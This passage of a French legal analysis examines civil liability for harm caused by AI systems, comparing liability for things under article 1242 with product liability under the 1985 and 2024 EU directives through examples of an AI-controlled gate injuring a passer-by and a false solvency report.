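A victim who cannot rely on contact with a moving thing has to prove that the AI system played an active part in causing the harm. Métais (2024), in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?*, warns that the complexity of the algorithms may make it very hard to show that an AI system was abnormal.

The task seems easier in other authors' accounts. Céline Castets-Renard notes that things equipped with AI are more active and autonomous than the things the rule has traditionally covered. Simonyan gives the example of software that overheats a sick person's room until the patient dies. A thermometer reading would show that something was abnormal, regardless of what had happened inside the program.

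The older cases support Simonyan. The courts looked at the colour of the wall and the broken glass without requiring a technical history of either. In another 2012 case, a teenager died after impaling himself on a metal rod in a neighbour's garden. The Cour de cassation found nothing abnormal about the rod, because it was doing what one would expect of a stake supporting a shrub. By that standard, a solvency report that calls a solvent company insolvent looks abnormal, because its only purpose is to show whether the company is solvent.

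The rating firm would reply that an occasional false report is normal, and a court might agree. The firm's argument would be even stronger if the report had contained only a low score, because it is hard to say that a company scored at 41 out of 100 should have had 55, whereas a finding of insolvency is either true or false.

### Dividing custody between provider and deployer

French law has an older way to divide liability for things that one company makes and another handles. In his 1946 thesis, Berthold Goldman proposed separating custody of a thing's structure from custody of its behaviour. Whoever is answerable for how the thing is made would be liable for its internal defects, and whoever is answerable for how it is used would be liable for the rest.

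The Cour de cassation adopted the idea on 5 January 1956 in a case about cylinders of liquid oxygen. One had exploded during unloading, and the expert could not establish why. The court held that an owner who hands a thing over remains liable unless the new holder can prevent the damage it may cause. A carrier, for example, can unload a cylinder gently but cannot inspect the inside. The appeal court should therefore have checked whether the holder could supervise and control every part of the cylinder.

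The Cours d'appel note suggests using this division to share liability for AI between the provider and the deployer, because of the system's autonomy. Grégoire Loiseau and Matthieu Bourgeois likewise associate structure with the designer and behaviour with the user.

But an AI system's behaviour depends largely on how it was built. Lémy Godefroy argues that users do not direct that behaviour, because the algorithm carries out its original programming. Simonyan concludes that the designer would often have both kinds of custody, which would make the division pointless. If the user had changed the code or settings, it might be impossible to tell which kind of custody the damage came from. Métais describes the division as one between the hardware maker and the software developer. This version leaves out the deployer and does not cover AI systems with no physical body.

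The courts have not used the division consistently either. They generally reserved it for things with a dangerous energy of their own. They applied it to a bottle of fizzy water in 1975 but refused to apply it to cigarettes in 2003. Vial reports that the courts gradually abandoned it, partly because special regimes came to cover many of the cases.

Luc Grynbaum objects that asking who could have prevented the damage complicates a form of liability that is supposed to be automatic. The question would also bring back the problem of opacity for a victim of AI. The passer-by would need to know whether the gate closed because the operator had left a camera dirty or because the system was bad at recognising people at dusk. She could sue both companies, but each would blame the other.

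A better solution would be to hold the operator liable to the passer-by and let the operator seek reimbursement from the manufacturer. This is close to what happened in Teffaine, where the owner was held liable for a defective weld he had not made. The division of custody would then affect only the two companies, which can investigate much more easily than the passer-by. Whether the passer-by could use article 1242 against the manufacturer depends on how that article fits with product liability.

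### The two cases compared

Because the gate is a tangible object that was moving when it hit the passer-by, the court would presume that it caused her injury, and she would not have to show that it behaved abnormally. The warehouse operator is the presumed custodian because it bought the gate. The operator also decides when the gate runs and can cut the power. It would be liable even if it had cleaned every camera and followed every instruction, in which case her fault claim would fail.

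The operator's best argument is that the manufacturer had kept control, for example by updating the system remotely and locking the settings. The operator could also argue that the claimant had tried to slip through a closing gate. That would probably reduce her compensation but not defeat the claim, because people do this often enough for a warehouse operator to expect it.

The supplier has a much weaker case. It would first have to persuade a court that software is a thing, or that the rating firm's computer caused the loss. The 2014 ruling on e-mails is a serious obstacle, because the customer read the report and then decided to give the contract to someone else. Because there was no physical contact, the supplier would also have to prove that the false report was abnormal. Even then, the rating firm and the software company could argue about which of them had custody. The supplier would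 do better to sue the rating firm for its fault in not checking the report.

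## Product liability as an alternative

The passer-by can sue the warehouse operator under article 1242 without proving fault, but it was the manufacturer that designed the gate and trained its AI system. Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code make producers liable when a defect in their product causes damage, whether or not they have a contract with the victim. Legal 500's *France Product Liability* traces these articles to a 1998 law that implemented a 1985 EU directive.

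### How the claim works

A producer is liable regardless of fault if the victim proves damage, a defect and a causal link between them, as Legal 500's *Legal Landscapes* explains. A product is defective if it does not offer the safety the public is entitled to expect. The court considers how the producer presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when it went into circulation. A product is not defective merely because a better one came out later. This matters for AI because companies often replace a system within months.

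An injury alone does not prove that a product is defective, because a sharp knife can cut someone and still be as safe as people expect. But the producer cannot escape liability just by showing that it followed industry standards or had official approval.

A product is any movable property, even if it is fixed to a building, so the gate qualifies. If the manufacturer had bought the AI system from another company and built it into the gate, the passer-by could sue both companies for her whole loss, provided the AI system was itself a product.

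### Why the older rules fit AI poorly

It is uncertain whether software sold on its own is a product under the 1998 law. French law classes intangible property as movable, which favours the victim. The justice minister also told a member of parliament in 1998 that the rules covered software, but ministerial answers do not bind the courts.

The information the software produces may not be a product, even if the software is. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A software company could compare a false solvency report to that column.

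Under the older rules, a producer also escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation. Suppose an update sent six months after the sale makes the gate worse at recognising people in dark coats. The manufacturer could argue that the gate was safe when it left the factory. The passer-by could reply that a gate able to change in this way without a safety check was defective from the start, but she would have to persuade the court.

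The producer has another defence if scientific and technical knowledge when the product was put into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The EU Court of Justice held in 1997 that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the producer knew. Engineers already know, for example, that cameras perform badly at dusk. The defence should therefore succeed only where no available test would have revealed the problem, so it is not enough that an error surprised the system's designers.

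### What the 2024 directive changes

In October 2024, the EU replaced the 1985 rules with *Directive (UE) 2024/2853 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. An AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Information is still not a product, so the difficulty raised by the horseradish case remains.

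Free and open-source software falls outside the regime if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software. The gate manufacturer could not avoid liability by blaming the volunteers who developed a free image-recognition model used in the gate.

The directive also covers digital services that a product needs in order to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer controls them. Internet access is not such a service, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may be defective. A gate that relies on a remote AI system should therefore stop safely if the network fails.

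Courts assessing a defect must now consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale, according to Houlié's written parliamentary question to the justice minister of December 2025, *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*. They must also consider cybersecurity and foreseeable interaction with other products.

Of the directive's changes, the concept of the manufacturer's control helps victims of AI most. According to the recitals, a product stays under that control while the manufacturer can supply software updates, either itself or through someone else. During that time, the manufacturer cannot argue that the defect arose after sale if the cause was its own software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The defence that the risk was undiscoverable also depends on what became known while the manufacturer kept control.

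In *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, written for the Paris Bar, Kowalski (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that has an accident because of a faulty remote update. The manufacturer can be liable even though the defect appeared after the sale. The same reasoning applies to the gate that stops recognising dark coats.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant can make a similar request. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge must protect trade secrets.

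French judges can already order a party to produce evidence. Under the directive, they must also be able to order the party to present it in an accessible and understandable way, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at the firm Reed Smith. The party may have to compile or classify the material instead of handing over files as they stand. Otherwise, the passer-by might receive a million lines of camera logs and be able to make little use of them.

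The directive then requires the court to presume a defect or causation in these situations:

| What the court presumes | Trigger | How it might apply to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant does not disclose evidence as ordered | The manufacturer withholds the test results |
| Defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The gate closes with more force than machinery rules allow |
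| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | A recording shows the gate closing on a person in full view of the camera |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The gate does not detect people reliably, and it has broken someone's arm |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely | Experts cannot explain the output, but the same version has closed on several people at dusk |

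The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions.

The last of these presumptions is aimed most directly at opaque systems. Kowalski writes that the judge may apply it, but under article 10 of the directive the court "shall" presume the defect or causal link once the conditions are met. It is therefore stronger than a judicial presumption under article 1382, which a judge may decline to draw.

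Much will depend on what courts regard as excessive difficulty. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws, and Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this. In France, a manufacturer might argue that an expert could settle the matter by running tests. The passer-by should have a strong counterargument if the tests would cost more than the compensation for a broken arm.

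### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim under the 2024 directive. They can recover for death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The directive removes the threshold for property damage, which is €500 in France. National law determines whether victims can also recover for pain and suffering, and French law allows it.

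The directive excludes property used only for work, but covers property with mixed uses. It is stricter about data, excluding any used even partly for professional purposes. A self-employed photographer could claim for a work van that she also uses for family trips, but not for files that she uses for both work and personal purposes.

Product liability does not cover purely economic loss either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear losses caused by an AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money.

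The supplier's claim therefore fails both because it is a company and because it lost a contract without suffering any injury or damage to property. The older French rules would not help it either. They let a business claim for damaged equipment, which the EU Court of Justice accepted in 2009, but not for a lost contract.

### Where French transposition stands

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and France looks set to miss the deadline. On 27 January 2026 the justice ministry consulted the Paris Bar on a draft amending articles 1245 to 1245-17. Kowalski found the draft broadly faithful but criticised what it left out:

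- It did not expressly mention medically recognised psychological harm.
- It did not mention the destruction or corruption of non-professional data.
- It did not deal expressly with companies that make software components for other products.

The omission of data seems the most serious, because the existing wording on injury and property does not easily cover lost photographs. The omission of components matters less, because the Code already makes the producer of a component liable together with the company that incorporated it. The same rule would cover software once the Code recognised it as a product.

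Lanphear and colleagues reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposition, while France had not yet published a text. On 25 November the economy minister presented the cabinet with a bill adapting French law to EU law, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026).

That bill may transpose the product liability directive, but this is unconfirmed. Its title, as given in Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, refers to economic, financial, energy, consumer, health and labour matters, which is broad enough to include the directive. actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* mentions foreign investment, the AI Act, environmental crime and compliance among the subjects of the bill's 52 articles, but does not list them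 all. Even if the bill includes the transposition, Parliament is very unlikely to pass it by 9 December. Parliament had still not adopted the previous bill of this kind when the government introduced this one.

The new regime applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the older rules continue to govern products placed on the market before that date. Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024), give a start date one day later because the original text contained an error that the EU has since corrected.

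The older rules will matter for years, since victims generally have ten years to sue from the date a product went into circulation. A gate sold in November 2026 could lead to a claim under the older rules in 2036. If the manufacturer substantially modifies the gate through a later update, the directive treats it as newly placed on the market, so the passer-by could argue that the new regime applies.

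If a product is sold after the deadline but before France transposes the directive, a victim cannot normally enforce the directive against a private company. But French courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. They could easily accept that software is a "movable", and they could use judicial presumptions to reach results close to those in the table. They could not rewrite a clear provision of the Code. A victim who lost as a result might be able to claim compensation from the French state.

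### When a victim can still plead fault

Product liability does not replace article 1240. Under article 1245-17, a producer remains liable for the consequences of its fault, and the directive's recitals preserve national claims based on fault. For damage that product liability covers, the courts also require the fault to be distinct from the product's lack of safety. Otherwise a victim could avoid the time limits and defences by describing the sale of a defective product as a fault.

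On 15 November 2023, the Cour de cassation explained what a distinct fault might be, in cases about Mediator, a diabetes drug that doctors widely prescribed for weight loss. It held that a victim can sue under the general fault rule if the producer kept a product in circulation knowing of its defect, or failed in its duty of vigilance about the product's risks.

Both examples apply well to AI. A gate manufacturer that learns its system misses people at dusk is at fault if it keeps selling the system. The duty of vigilance could also reach a manufacturer that never reads its incident reports. Inadequate testing before release is a harder case, because the manufacturer could argue that the inadequate testing is merely how the product became defective.

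A fault claim is most useful when it is too late to bring a product claim or the producer has a special defence. For injuries that take a long time to appear, the directive allows 25 years instead of ten to bring a product claim. This extension would not help the passer-by whose arm was broken by a gate, because that injury is obvious at once.

A claimant does not lose her product liability claim by pleading the wrong article. The Cour de cassation held in 2017, in a farmer's case against Monsanto over a herbicide, that judges must apply the product liability rules when they cover the facts, even if the claimant has not relied on them.

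The supplier's loss falls outside product liability, and the directive leaves claims for such losses to other rules. The supplier can therefore argue that releasing an untested rating system was a fault, without having to show that this fault is distinct from a defect.

### Whether article 1242 is closed against producers

The passer-by would prefer to sue the manufacturer as custodian of the gate, because she would not have to prove a defect. EU law largely prevents this. In a Spanish case decided on 25 April 2002, a patient who said a blood transfusion had infected her with hepatitis C wanted to rely on national rules more generous than the 1985 directive. The EU Court of Justice held that a country cannot keep its own general regime of producer liability that has the same basis as the directive. Claims with a different basis, such as fault or the warranty against hidden defects, remain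 available.

The Cour de cassation applied this reasoning to liability for things in 2018. It held that such a claim against a producer does not have a different basis if it rests on the product's lack of safety. This leaves little room for using custody of structure against a manufacturer, since that doctrine also rests on defects.

The answer might be different if the manufacturer also operated the gate, for example from a remote control centre. It would then be liable as the gate's operator rather than as its maker. This distinction would be hard to draw for an AI system that the manufacturer updates every week.

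The passer-by can still use article 1242 against the warehouse operator, which did not make the gate. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a boy burned by a defective heated mattress during surgery in Besançon. It held that the directive did not prevent France from making the hospital liable without fault, because the hospital had used the mattress rather than produced it. The passer-by can therefore sue the operator as custodian and the manufacturer as producer in the same proceedings.

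### Whether defect is the right test for AI

Supporters of product liability focus on who can make a system safer. The German scholar Gerhard Wagner argues that autonomous systems move control from users to manufacturers, who decide how the machine behaves in traffic or around people, and that liability should move with it. Simonyan prefers defect to fault as the more objective test, which also favours product liability. The European Parliament and Council describe strict liability as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly.

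Borghetti doubts that the concept of defect works for algorithms. To decide whether a gate's AI system is defective, a court must compare it with something. A human attendant would make different mistakes, so a system could cause fewer accidents overall and still cause one that no attendant would. Comparing it with the best system on the market would make every other system look defective, and comparing it with an average system would require data that victims do not have.

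This is a serious objection for systems that make rare and scattered errors. It is less serious for the gate, because the public expects a powered gate not to crush people, whoever or whatever operates it. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the EU Court of Justice also held that a device could be defective because others in the same series had an abnormally high risk of failure, even though nobody had found a fault in that particular device. Gates running the same software are at least as alike as pacemakers from the same production line. But the court stressed how much patients depend on such implants, so a manufacturer would argue that a gate does not need to be as safe.

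In July 2025, Bertolini's study for the European Parliament proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems. The victim would not have to prove a defect, and she would know whom to sue because a single operator would be liable. That operator could insure against accidents without having to guess how courts would define a defect.

However, the AI Act's high-risk category is a poor guide to who needs this protection. It includes systems that sort job applications, where the typical harm is unfair treatment, but may exclude the gate. Courts would have to decide whether a system is high-risk before deciding who pays. A single defendant could also be insolvent, so the scheme would need compulsory insurance or a fund. EU governments could not agree on the much more modest AI Liability Directive, so they seem unlikely to agree on this soon.

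France could not introduce the scheme's rules for manufacturers on its own, because the 2024 directive forbids national rules stricter than its own within its scope. France has more freedom to set rules for operators, and article 1242 already gives victims much of what the study proposes when a tangible machine causes the harm.

The passer-by has a strong claim against the manufacturer under either version of product liability, though the court could reduce her compensation if she had ignored a warning light. The old doubt about software does not affect her, because the gate and its AI system came as one tangible product. If the gate went on sale before 9 December 2026, she must prove the defect without the new presumptions, and an expert's test of the gate with a dummy at dusk may be enough. Under the new rules, a recording of the gate closing on her might be enough to establish a defect,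 unless the manufacturer can show another cause.
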